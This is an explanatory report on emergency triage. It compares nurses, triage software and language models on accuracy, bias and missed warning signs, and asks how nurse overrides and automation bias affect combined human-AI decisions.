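Nurses' errors affect some groups of patients more than others. After adjusting for age, vital signs, other illnesses and many other factors, Sax and colleagues (2023) found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than White patients. Black men had a 41% higher risk than White women. These are relative differences, so if nurses undertriage 3 in every 100 White patients, an 18.5% higher risk means about 3.6 in every 100 Black patients. HealthDay (2023) reports a separate study of 249,829 visits to seven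 emergency departments, in which White patients received more urgent ESI levels than Hispanic patients.

Such studies compare different people, so unrecorded differences in how ill they were could explain part of the gap. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by changing only the patient's sex. The researchers trained Mistral NeMo 12B, a 2024 language model, to imitate the triage levels that nurses at a French hospital had recorded. A second model then rewrote each record, switching the patient's sex but leaving the symptoms unchanged.

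A model trained on nurses' triage decisions was 1.1 percentage points more likely to assign a less urgent level to the female version of a record than to the male version. When the researchers repeated the test on American records, the difference was 2.2 points. Both effects are small, averaging about one or two hundredths of a level per patient. They are also only indirect evidence of how nurses treat patients in person, because the test used a model and written records.

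Sax and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since the risk of undertriage in their study was 19% lower for women than for men. Both results can be right, because the Kaiser rules identify undertriage by the treatment a patient later received. If doctors fail to recognise a woman's heart attack and do not treat it, the rules may count her low triage level as correct. Software trained to predict admissions and intensive care has the same problem, because it also learns any bias in who receives them.

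Language models can also react to details that should not affect urgency. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten models on children's cases. They first asked for an ESI level based on the clinical facts. Then they added one detail to the same case, such as homelessness, a lack of insurance or a history of drug use, and asked again. They told the models to ignore such information.

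Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, changed the triage level it assigned in 16.02% of these comparisons. After the researchers trained it on triage cases, the rate fell to 5.27%. Not every change was an error, because some of the added details, such as a recent hospital stay for a related complaint, could reasonably make a nurse more cautious. Larger models and models designed for medicine were not reliably more consistent, so a hospital can't assume they will be fairer and has to test the model it plans to use.

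One advantage of software is that developers can run such tests thousands of times and then change the program. When Guerra-Adames and colleagues retrained their model on records without any mention of sex, the gap between men and women disappeared. A hospital can't hide a patient's sex from a nurse who is looking at the patient. But removing this information has a drawback, because sex sometimes matters medically, for example when abdominal pain might be due to a pregnancy.

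### From the finished record to the front door

A finished triage record reflects much of the nurse's skill. If the nurse has recorded that a man with indigestion is sweating, software that rates him a 2 from that record has done the easier part of the job. At a kiosk, the software would have to get that fact from the man himself, who may not mention it.

In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 425 completed emergency records and asked for an ESI level for each. They then turned the records into simulated conversations between a nurse and a patient, and asked for a level at five points in each conversation. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, both released in 2026.

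The researchers measured agreement with the correct level by quadratic weighted kappa. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. With completed records, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.701, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.592. Every model did worse on the conversations than on the records, and giving the models more of the conversation generally did not help.

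The models' answers depended mostly on the opening exchange, in which the patient gives the chief complaint. When the researchers deleted that exchange, the scores changed at every later point, but deleting later parts of the conversation had almost no effect. A model that works like this would choose a triage level for "indigestion" and barely adjust it when a patient later mentioned that he was sweating.

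The models could find the relevant facts when asked, but had difficulty using them to choose a triage level. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both picked out warning signs from the later parts of the conversations, and found more in the sicker patients. But in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could examine, the correct level became less likely as the conversation went on. Turning on extended reasoning did not solve the problem.

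Three clinicians did far better than the models on a sample of 50 conversations, scoring between 0.887 and 0.943, while the best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.295. Both the clinicians and the models could choose when to commit to a triage level, and the clinicians tended to wait for more information.

The gap may be smaller with real patients. A language model wrote these conversations from cases with known levels, which could have made the right answer unusually clear to an experienced clinician. For comparison, two senior nurses in the Hong Kong study agreed with each other at 0.887 when they read real notes. But the models also failed to improve during 50 other conversations written by clinicians, so the simulation is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Later models may have overcome this weakness, but a good score on completed records would not show that they had.

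The choice of records can also make software look more accurate than it would be in practice. Aljohani and colleagues began with about 117,600 children's visits but used 352 for their main test, selecting ones with substantial clinical information and fairly complete documentation. That makes sense in an experiment about bias, since missing data would make the result harder to interpret, but triage staff also see patients who can't give a history or whose records are nearly empty.

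Hospital prediction tools have lost accuracy in live use before. Wong and Wong cite two warning systems for deteriorating patients, the Epic Sepsis Model and the Rothman Index, that performed materially worse in independent evaluations after hospitals had adopted them. The reasons included missing data and differences in patients and routines between hospitals. Wong and Wong's own system has so far run only on stored notes from one hospital.

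## What does a person at the desk notice or do that software may miss?

Software that works from a triage record depends on what somebody at the desk noticed and wrote down. Several studies have measured what people add by looking at the patient and found that it is often a lot. That doesn't settle who should choose the acuity level, because a nurse can record an observation for software to use in choosing it.

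### A quick look at the patient

At a Danish hospital in 2013, phlebotomists (staff who take blood samples) sorted emergency patients into four levels of urgency based on a quick look at each patient and the main complaint. Trained nurses rated the same patients with the hospital's formal scale, which uses vital signs and the complaint. *Comparison of systematic triage with clinical assessment in prediction of short-term mortality* (Iversen, Forberg and colleagues, 2015) found that the phlebotomists' ratings predicted death within 30 days better than the formal scale did, with an AUC of 0.73 against 0.62 across 6,383 admissions. The two ratings agreed barely more often than by chance.

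The phlebotomists were inexperienced at this, so the signs they noticed can't have been very subtle. Some were probably signs of age and frailty, which make death within a month more likely but don't always mean that a patient needs a doctor in the next few minutes. The result may also be due as much to a weak scale as to the value of a glance. *The Copenhagen Triage Algorithm is non-inferior to a traditional triage algorithm* reports a randomised trial of a scale that combines vital signs with a nurse's basic clinical assessment. This scale predicted death better than the traditional one, and short-term mortality was not meaningfully higher among patients triaged with it.

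Trained nurses can do much better than the Danish figures suggest. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) compared nurses' triage categories with five scores calculated mainly from vital signs, using 361,927 visits to a hospital in Rome. The nurses' categories predicted death or admission to intensive care within 24 hours with an AUC of 0.872, about the same as the best score (0.875) and higher than the other four.

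When cut-offs were set so that the nurses and the best score each caught about 60% of these patients, the nurses put 350 of every 10,000 other patients in the top category, while the score would have flagged 600. The nurses had seen the vital signs too, so the difference probably comes from what else they knew, such as the complaint and how the patient looked. But these scores are simple sums of points, and machine-learning tools that also use the complaint and medical history are harder for nurses to outperform.

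An Austrian study, *The Value of the First Clinical Impression as Assessed by 18 Observations* (Tschoellitsch, Krummenacker and colleagues, 2023), examined which visible signs matter. A final-year medical student watched 1,506 adults from the moment they entered the triage room until the nurse began taking a history, and noted 18 things about each, including posture, skin colour, breathing and shoes. The researchers then used machine learning, rather than the student's judgement, to predict hospital admission (AUC 0.80) and a rating in the top two urgency levels (AUC 0.73) from these notes. The most useful facts included age, whether the patient could walk, how they were breathing and whether they had brought a suitcase.

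A camera could in principle record much of that list. Walking, posture and suitcases are easy to see, and a microphone could pick up noisy breathing. Skin colour is harder to judge because it varies with the lighting and from person to person. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) describes an AI that can also guide patients' movements during a live video call.

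Other signs need touch. Sebat, Sebat and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients*, studied 4,581 ward patients for whom staff had called an emergency team. Eight bedside observations predicted death within 24 hours better than a standard vital-sign score did (AUC 0.790 against 0.704). They included cold skin and slow capillary refill, when a fingertip takes more than three seconds to regain its colour after being pressed. A thermal sensor might detect cold skin, but checking capillary refill still requires pressing the finger.

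Sweating did not predict death among those patients, who were already very ill, but it could be the most important sign in the man with indigestion. Software would have to learn what a sign means for a particular complaint, as well as how to detect it.

For now, somebody has to be there to look at the patient and record what they see, but that person doesn't have to choose the triage level. In *Modification of the Emergency Severity Index Improves Mortality Prediction in Older Patients*, adding a physician's score for how ill the patient looked made the ESI better at predicting death in people with vague complaints. A hospital could give the same score to software as another input.

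### A nurse's worry

Nurses notice some things that are hard to put on a list. Experienced nurses interviewed for *Assessments Under Pressure* thought that structured systems could miss changes in behaviour or skin colour that they had learned over the years to recognise. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four American hospital wards to rate their worry about patients from 0 to 4, at the start of each shift and whenever it changed.

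On an average day, a patient on these wards had a 0.15% chance of moving to intensive care. After a score of 3 or 4 the chance was 2.6%, and after a score of 4 it was 5.8%. Reviewers who didn't know the scores looked at 492 occasions when a nurse suspected that a patient was deteriorating, and agreed with the nurse in 380 (77%). They agreed less often with nurses who had under a year's experience (68%) than with more experienced nurses (79%).

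These figures may slightly overstate how well nurses' worry predicts a transfer, since a worried nurse calls for help and the call may lead to the transfer. Ward nurses also have hours to get to know a patient, whereas a triage nurse has minutes. But worry seems to be informative in emergency departments too. Zelis, Mauritz and colleagues (2019), in *Short-term mortality in older medical emergency patients can be predicted*, found that nurses' concern predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.75, the same as physicians' concern. The patients' own views of their health had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.69, so a kiosk that relies on self-report has weaker information to work with.

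Clinicians can sometimes form such an impression without seeing the patient. In *Acute internal medicine physicians' clinical intuition based on acute care telephone referral*, physicians who had only heard about patients by telephone predicted hospital admission with an AUC of 0.72. A nurse in another room might therefore help, though probably less than one at the desk.

Software can make use of nurses' worry without nurses having to report it. Nurses check on a patient more often when they are worried, and an American system called CONCERN estimates risk partly from the frequency and timing of these checks. In a randomised trial in 74 hospital units, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients in units using the system died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units.

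*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on records from American intensive care units. Of the patients flagged by a vital-sign score alone, 12% later died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 26% of those flagged by a model that also used how often nurses made entries in the record. Part of the improvement may have come from training the model, since the score used a fixed cut-off. These systems depend on nurses being at the bedside. Sarah Rossetti, one of CONCERN's developers, says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that CONCERN would not work without nurses' judgements.

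Some evidence also suggests that nurses have little to add once they have filled in the record. In six New York emergency departments, 574 nurses predicted whether each patient would be admitted. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the software 86.7%. Combining the two gave 86.2%, so the nurses' yes-or-no answers didn't help. The software's inputs already included the ESI level and the triage note, so nurses apparently knew little that would help predict admission beyond what they had recorded.

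Staff also miss a lot when they rely on first impressions. Nurses at one Canadian hospital identified only 30–40% of the patients who were later admitted, according to *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions*. Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues (2025) found in *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients* that Swiss physicians' first impressions were better than blood tests at identifying bacterial infections, but identified only 57% of the patients who died within 30 days.

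A nurse's worry is a good reason to overrule a low urgency rating. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a review of mostly retrospective studies, found that nurses often report worrying before a patient's vital signs change. The software may have nothing to react to at that point, so a person needs the power to at least make the rating more urgent.

### What patients tell a screen

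Software that takes a patient's history depends on what the patient chooses to type. University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote simulated reports of unusual headaches and flu-like symptoms. The researchers led them to believe that either an AI chatbot or a doctor would read their reports. Reports for the chatbot averaged 228.7 characters, about a tenth shorter than the 255.6 for the doctor. The chatbot reports were also less suitable for judging urgency, even when the writers had the symptoms at the time.

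Missing words could change a patient's acuity level, depending on which words they are. "And I've come out in a sweat" is 28 characters long, about the same as the average difference. Leaving it out could change the man's level from 2 to 3, while leaving out what he was watching on television would not affect it.

The researchers suspect that people write less because they expect AI to match them to a standard pattern and ignore what is particular to them. They suggest showing patients an example of a good description and having the software ask for missing details, as a nurse would. But in an experiment described in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, people who used a chatbot were worse at identifying a condition than people who used their usual sources, and no better at choosing where to seek care.

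Embarrassing subjects may be an exception. Survey researchers have long found that people admit to drug use and some sexual behaviour more readily on a computer than to an interviewer. A patient might also prefer a touchscreen to saying such things aloud in front of a queue, although hospital check-in, unlike many surveys, is not anonymous. The Würzburg result concerns headaches and flu, which carry little stigma, so it may not apply to more embarrassing subjects.

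The experiment varied who people thought would read their words. A hospital might therefore recover some of the lost detail by having a nurse read the answers and telling patients so. Software could still propose the triage level.

### Patients who can't manage the screen

Many emergency patients don't speak for themselves, even when a person checks them in. In the Austrian study, 56.6% of patients talked to the staff on arrival, while ambulance crews spoke for 33.7% and companions for 9.6%. About 6% of patients seemed disoriented, and 4% had faces distorted by pain. These proportions would be lower among walk-in patients, who are the most likely to use a kiosk, but walk-in patients with these difficulties still need another way to check in.

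A confused patient who gives up halfway through a questionnaire may leave the same record as someone who got bored and went to the desk. A nurse can see the difference, which matters because new confusion can be enough to make a patient a level 2. A kiosk could at least alert staff whenever somebody stops.

Software could either raise or lower the language barrier. Glasgow's kiosk questionnaire is only in English, but a touchscreen could offer many languages more quickly than most hospitals could find an interpreter. Patients and staff interviewed for *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, a Swedish study, said language and technical skills affected how well people described their symptoms. One clinician thought physical pain was easier to explain to the software than mental distress.

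A deaf patient who reads easily may prefer a screen to a conversation through a glass partition, but may then miss a nurse calling their name. Someone whose first language is a sign language may find written questions difficult. A patient who can't read needs recorded speech or a helper, and may be too embarrassed to ask for either. A relative who helps also chooses the words, so the software may record only "he's just tired" for a man who is hard to wake.

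Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, worries that software will treat the ability to describe an illness as a sign of how much care somebody needs. This is a particular danger when the software rates an incomplete questionnaire as though it were complete. Patients who can answer with help only need staff present to give it, but when a patient can't answer, a clinician has to decide the triage level because the software has too little information.

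### After the rating

Much of what worries nurses happens after the first assessment. In the American ward study, nurses gave a score of 3 or 4 only 82 times at the start of a shift, but raised a score to 3 or 4 405 times later in the shift. A questionnaire completed on arrival can't include such changes. Swedish staff in *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care* similarly complained that the software's report could be out of date by the time they saw the patient.

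Denmark's national triage scale includes scheduled reassessments. Hvid, Arvig and colleagues spent about 90 hours observing three Danish emergency departments for *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice* (2026) and concluded that triage continues throughout a patient's admission. Staff kept adjusting priorities as patients moved between areas, often using knowledge that they didn't routinely record.

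Wearable sensors could do part of this work better than a nurse because they can measure a pulse continuously, but *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* recommends regular nurse checks alongside them. In that study of surgical patients, nurses who were worried about patients with complications often cited the patient's own report of feeling worse. A tablet could prompt waiting patients every half hour to report whether they feel worse, but the software would have to act on the answer, and the language models that Srirag and colleagues tested were poor at using later evidence.

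Someone also has to respond. When ward nurses gave the highest worry score, they called a doctor or other provider 98% of the time, but the provider came to the bedside in only 43% of cases. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* argues that monitoring may depend on the whole chain from measurement to treatment, not just on accurate detection. An alert from a waiting-room sensor doesn't help if every nurse is busy. Software can handle routine rechecks, but a clinician has to decide what to do when one is abnormal.

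Explaining things to patients may require a person less than one would expect. One participant in the video consultation study praised the AI for explaining jargon, and another felt more rushed with human doctors. Software could tell the man why he is waiting and which symptoms to report. It can't fetch a blanket, ice or painkillers, or sit with someone who is panicking. Those jobs require a person to be there, but that person doesn't have to be someone who sets acuity levels.

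But if the man returns to the desk after 40 minutes and says that his rating must be wrong, his objection is informative enough to justify another look. It shouldn't change his level automatically, because patients' views of their own health predict death less well than nurses' concern does. A receptionist without the authority to arrange another look can only calm him down, which could do harm if he sits back down and stops complaining.

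Britain introduced Martha's Rule after staff did not act on a family's concerns about their 13-year-old daughter and she died of sepsis. The rule lets anyone alarmed about a patient, including a relative, start an urgent clinical review, according to Sebat and colleagues. A similar right in the waiting room would only work if a clinician could examine the man again and change his triage level.

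## What happens when nurse and software decide together?

A nurse who can overrule triage software may catch more or fewer urgent patients than the software would alone. In the largest hospital study of such a tool, triage improved modestly after nurses began to see its recommendations, but the study can't show how much of the improvement the tool caused. More worryingly, clinicians in experiments elsewhere in medicine often follow a computer's wrong advice.

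### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose 100 urgent patients arrive and the software puts 80 of them in level 1 or 2. A nurse sees every recommendation and can change it. The number of urgent patients who end up in the top two levels is then:

final catches = software's catches + misses the nurse corrects − catches the nurse undoes

If the software catches 80 of 100 urgent patients, and a nurse moves up 10 of the 20 it missed but moves down 6 of the 80 it caught, together they catch 80 + 10 − 6 = 84. A second nurse who also corrects 10 misses but undoes 15 catches brings the total to 80 + 10 − 15 = 75, which is fewer than the software would have caught alone. The hospital might not realise this, because both nurses can truthfully describe ten cases in which they corrected the software's mistake.

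The balance changes as software improves, since there are fewer misses to correct and more catches to undo. The first nurse corrected half of the misses and undid 7.5% of the catches. If the software caught 95 of the 100 patients, a nurse with the same habits would correct 2.5 misses and undo about 7 catches, leaving about 90 patients caught. This nurse would raise the total if the software alone caught fewer than 87 patients, but lower it if the software caught more. Real habits would probably change with the software. If most of the remaining misses were patients like the sweating man, whose warning sign never reached the record, a nurse at the desk might correct far more than half of them.

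A nurse who accepts every recommendation corrects none of the software's misses and undoes none of its catches, so the pair still catches 80. Automation bias therefore can't make the pair worse than the software alone, but it can make the pair worse than a nurse who would have caught 85 without help. Algorithm aversion can make the pair worse than the software alone, because a nurse who distrusts good recommendations undoes more catches.

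The equation covers only urgent patients, so a hospital also has to count the false alarms that nurses add and remove.

### Three emergency departments before and after TriageGO

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025) covers 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States. It compares the 180 days before each department introduced TriageGO, the tool that turns predicted risks into a recommended triage level, with the 180 days after. Nurses saw the recommendation, said whether they agreed, and chose the level themselves.

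Before the change, nurses assigned level 1 or 2 to 78.8% of the patients who later needed critical care. Afterwards, they did so for 83.1%. The share did not change significantly for patients who needed emergency surgery.

The distribution of levels changed much more, according to figures in Levin and colleagues.

| Level the nurse assigned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
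| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

Nurses caught a larger share of the critically ill while putting a smaller share of all patients in the urgent levels. This is the study's best evidence that they were sorting patients better, because greater caution alone would have raised both shares. They also gave urgent levels to older patients and low levels to younger patients more often, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article about the study.

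The median stay also fell, from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool. One plausible reason is that more patients qualified for the fast track, where they don't need a bed. The departments handled 9.6% more visits without extra space or staff, which Levin and colleagues treat as a benefit of the faster flow.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time. The first department began using the tool in May 2021, so its "before" period was a pandemic winter, and visits may have risen afterwards because people were less afraid to come. The two half-years also covered different seasons. The departments started on different dates, the last in April 2023, so a single event is unlikely to explain all the results. But there was no comparison group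 of similar hospitals without the tool, and any training or extra attention to triage that came with the tool could have helped nurses even if the recommendations did not.

The tool's maker funded the study. A companion paper, *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), lists three people who worked on the main study as affiliated with Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, which sells TriageGO. These ties are a reason to want a replication by people with nothing to gain from the result. The study also didn't establish whether patients ended up healthier, so it supports claims of better triage levels and shorter stays, but not of lives saved.

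### Did agreeing with the tool make nurses better?

Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Those with high agreement rates generally outperformed the tool, while those with low rates did worse than it. A manager could easily conclude that nurses should agree with the tool more often.

But a nurse who always agreed with the software would perform exactly as well as it did. The high-agreement nurses could beat it only by overriding it sometimes and, in terms of the override equation, correcting more errors than they added. The low-agreement nurses added more errors than they corrected.

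Accurate judges also tend to agree even when neither influences the other. Suppose the only question is whether a patient is urgent, and the software answers correctly 80% of the time. One nurse is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and neither sees the software's answer. If their errors are unrelated to the software's, the more accurate nurse will agree with it in 74% of cases (both right in 72%, both wrong in 2%). The less accurate nurse will agree with it in 56% (both right in 48%, both wrong in 8%).

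This reproduces the pattern in the study, even though the software has had no effect on either nurse. The nurse who agrees with the software more often is more accurate than it is, and the nurse who agrees less often is less accurate. Telling both nurses to follow the software every time would raise the weaker nurse's accuracy from 60% to 80% and lower the better nurse's from 90% to 80%.

Taylor and colleagues recognise this problem. *What if AI ran ER triage?* quotes their suggestion that the high-agreement nurses may have "possessed greater clinical acumen independent of" the tool and so known when to follow it. The mix of patients could also matter, because a nurse who happens to see many clear-cut cases will more often agree with the software and be right. A trial could settle the question by randomly choosing the shifts on which nurses see the recommendation.

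### Adding nurses' predictions at Mount Sinai

The Mount Sinai study tested a different way of combining nurse and software. Nurses in six New York emergency departments predicted which patients would be admitted. They didn't see the software's predictions, so they couldn't follow or override them. The researchers combined the two sets of predictions mathematically afterwards.

Nover and colleagues trained the model on 1.8 million past visits and tested it on 46,912 new visits in September and October 2024. The nurses identified 64.8% of the patients who were later admitted and correctly predicted that 85.7% of the others would go home. With a cut-off of 30%, the model identified 70.8% of admissions and correctly classified 85.4% of all patients.

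These percentages imply that about one patient in five was admitted. For every 1,000 patients, the model would identify about 139 of 196 admissions, compared with 127 for the nurses, and would wrongly predict admission for about 89 people, compared with 115. The model made fewer errors of both kinds, so its advantage doesn't come from predicting admission more often.

The nurses' predictions added nothing to the model's accuracy, but Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* quotes a senior researcher on the study as saying it shows how human expertise and machine learning "can work hand in hand". That is a fair description of the whole process, since triage nurses wrote much of the information the model used.

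More detailed predictions might have helped. Nurses could only answer yes or no, so the researchers could not give more weight to a nurse who was almost certain than to one who was guessing. Admission is also a different question from urgency. The man with indigestion, for example, might well be admitted under either nurse's rating.

### Is the Istanbul mortality result credible?

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports that AI-supported triage greatly reduced deaths. The study compared three methods at a busy public hospital in Istanbul over 23 days in 2024, with nurses using each method to triage 6,000 adults. The methods were Infermedica, decision-support software that recommends an urgency category based on answers to questions about symptoms; the ESI; and the Manchester system, which uses a flowchart for each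 type of complaint.

| | Infermedica | ESI | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a physician | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Patients with complications | 4.4% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Patients classed as "poor risk" | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |

The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47) and 39% lower than with the ESI. Infermedica uses the 61% figure in its marketing and says it neither conducted nor sponsored the study.

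An effect that large would be remarkable for any change in emergency care, and it is hard to see how triage could have produced it here. Boğa excluded patients who had unstable vital signs or needed immediate lifesaving treatment, so the people with the most to gain from faster triage weren't in the study. For the patients who were, the average waiting time differed by 20 minutes between Infermedica and Manchester. Some patients do die because of a 20-minute delay, but to explain the effect, such delays would have to account for most of the deaths in the Manchester group.

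The number of deaths implied by such a narrow confidence interval is even harder to explain. The standard error of the odds ratio's logarithm is about (ln 0.47 − ln 0.32) ÷ 3.92, or 0.098, and its square is 0.0096. That square can't be smaller than 1 divided by the number of deaths in either group, so each group must have had roughly 100 deaths or more among its 6,000 patients.

Death rates recorded at other hospitals are far lower. *Comparative analysis of emergency department admissions* (Şanci, Bayram and colleagues, 2025) reports 495 deaths after 572,443 emergency visits to ten Turkish public hospitals in the spring of 2019, or about 5 per 6,000 visits, including deaths elsewhere in the hospital. A Korean study, *Epidemiology of patients who died in the emergency departments*, reports 34,086 deaths in emergency departments over 36.5 million visits, or about 6 per 6,000, not counting people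 who arrived in cardiac arrest. The Istanbul patients were older than the Turkish average, since the study took only adults and about 30% of them were over 65. Age might explain a death rate a few times higher, but it is unlikely to explain one about 20 times higher, especially since the sample excluded the most unstable patients.

The groups also don't look randomly assigned. "Poor risk" meant severely impaired vital signs, life-threatening symptoms or a need for immediate treatment, and Boğa applied the same definition to all three groups. The Manchester group had twice as many such patients as the Infermedica group. With 6,000 people in each, chance would almost never produce that gap. If the Manchester patients were sicker on arrival, more of them would have died under any triage method. The study excluded unstable patients, so it should not have had 2,404 people in this category.

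Several smaller details are also inconsistent. The paper describes the study as both randomised and observational, and the ethics approval dates from June 2025, seven months after data collection ended. Reviewers checked 300 charts per group for triage errors, but Infermedica's reported error rate of 0.93% would mean errors in 2.8 charts. On a ten-point satisfaction scale, every Infermedica patient scored the visit 8 or higher and every Manchester patient scored it 8 or lower, which would be extraordinary among thousands of emergency patients.

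An earlier comparison of the ESI and Manchester systems at the same hospital, *The effects of patient triage management strategies on clinical outcomes* (Boğa, 2025), has similar problems. It gives two different death counts for each group of 6,000 patients (59 and 122 for the ESI, 170 and 328 for Manchester) and two different sets of study dates.

Triage alone therefore cannot credibly explain the mortality difference, and the other results deserve little weight until someone reconciles the figures. Boğa also warns against inferring causation. Even if the study were flawless, readers could learn little from it about shared decisions without knowing how often nurses overrode Infermedica and whether they were right.

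### When clinicians follow wrong advice

Experiments can measure how each clinician responds to wrong recommendations, which hospital studies usually miss, because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong. In a British experiment, *Automation bias: empirical results assessing influencing factors* (2014), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt gave 26 general practitioners 20 prescribing cases each. The doctors chose a treatment, saw a computer's advice and could then change their choice.

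The computer's advice corrected a doctor's wrong answer in 13.1% of cases and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 5.2%, so accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points. About one patient in twenty would still have received a worse prescription because of the advice. The override equation applies here too, but with the computer correcting the doctor.

More recent advice comes from language models, which can make a wrong answer sound convincing. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. One group received sound suggestions throughout, while the other received suggestions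 with deliberate errors in three cases.

Doctors shown incorrect suggestions by the system scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. They were free to ignore the suggestions and knew from their training that such systems make mistakes.

The size of that loss depends on how often the advice is wrong. If all 14 points came from the three flawed cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each. If the software erred in one case out of ten, the average loss would then be about 3 points. But clinicians who rarely see errors may stop looking for them, so the loss per error could be larger in a hospital where the software is usually right.

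*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether on-screen explanations help clinicians notice bad advice, and found no clear benefit. The 457 American hospital clinicians in the study judged why patients had acute breathing failure. Without help, they were right 73.0% of the time. A good model with explanations raised this by 4.4 points. A deliberately biased model, which for instance favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. That 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance, even though the explanations showed that the model relied on irrelevant parts of the image.

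Triage nurses also have very little time. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned 7% of initially correct estimates. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but when they happened, it seemed to make the experts rely more heavily on the advice.

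None of these experiments took place at a triage desk. The participants were mostly doctors working from text or images, whereas a triage nurse can see the patient and may notice signs, such as sweating, that give a reason to doubt the software's rating. On the other hand, the doctors had several minutes for each case and no queue. The experiments are good evidence that wrong advice can mislead trained clinicians, but weak evidence of how often it would mislead a triage nurse.

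### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and their tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews.

On average, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, which means that the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people working alone. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Both findings can be true of the same hospital. If nurses alone catch 70 urgent patients in 100, the software alone catches 85 and the two together catch 80, then nurses catch 10 more patients with the software than without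 it, but 5 fewer than the software would catch alone.

Vendors naturally compare nurses who use the tool with nurses who don't, as the TriageGO study did. That comparison is the right one for deciding whether to buy decision support. To decide whether a nurse should approve every output, a hospital needs to compare the nurse and software working together with the software alone, and few triage studies report that comparison.

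The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people did better, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI did better. In one experiment on identifying birds in pictures, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at telling when the computer is wrong, which would also explain the results for the high-agreement nurses.

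The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to choose between options, as in triage. Results were better for tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, but far fewer experiments tested these.

In many of the experiments, the person and the AI had the same information, so the person could contribute only a second opinion on it. A triage nurse often has information that the software lacks, so these results don't mean that nurses will make good triage software worse.

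Later experiments with language models have had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% scored by those with only ordinary reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Those with access apparently gained little because they didn't make much use of it.

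Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) got a better result in *From Tool to Teammate* by changing how the doctor and the AI worked together. Their system showed where the doctor's reasoning and the AI's agreed and differed. Among 70 clinicians, those using ordinary sources scored 75%. Those working with the AI scored 85% if they saw its opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, but neither group outperformed the AI alone.

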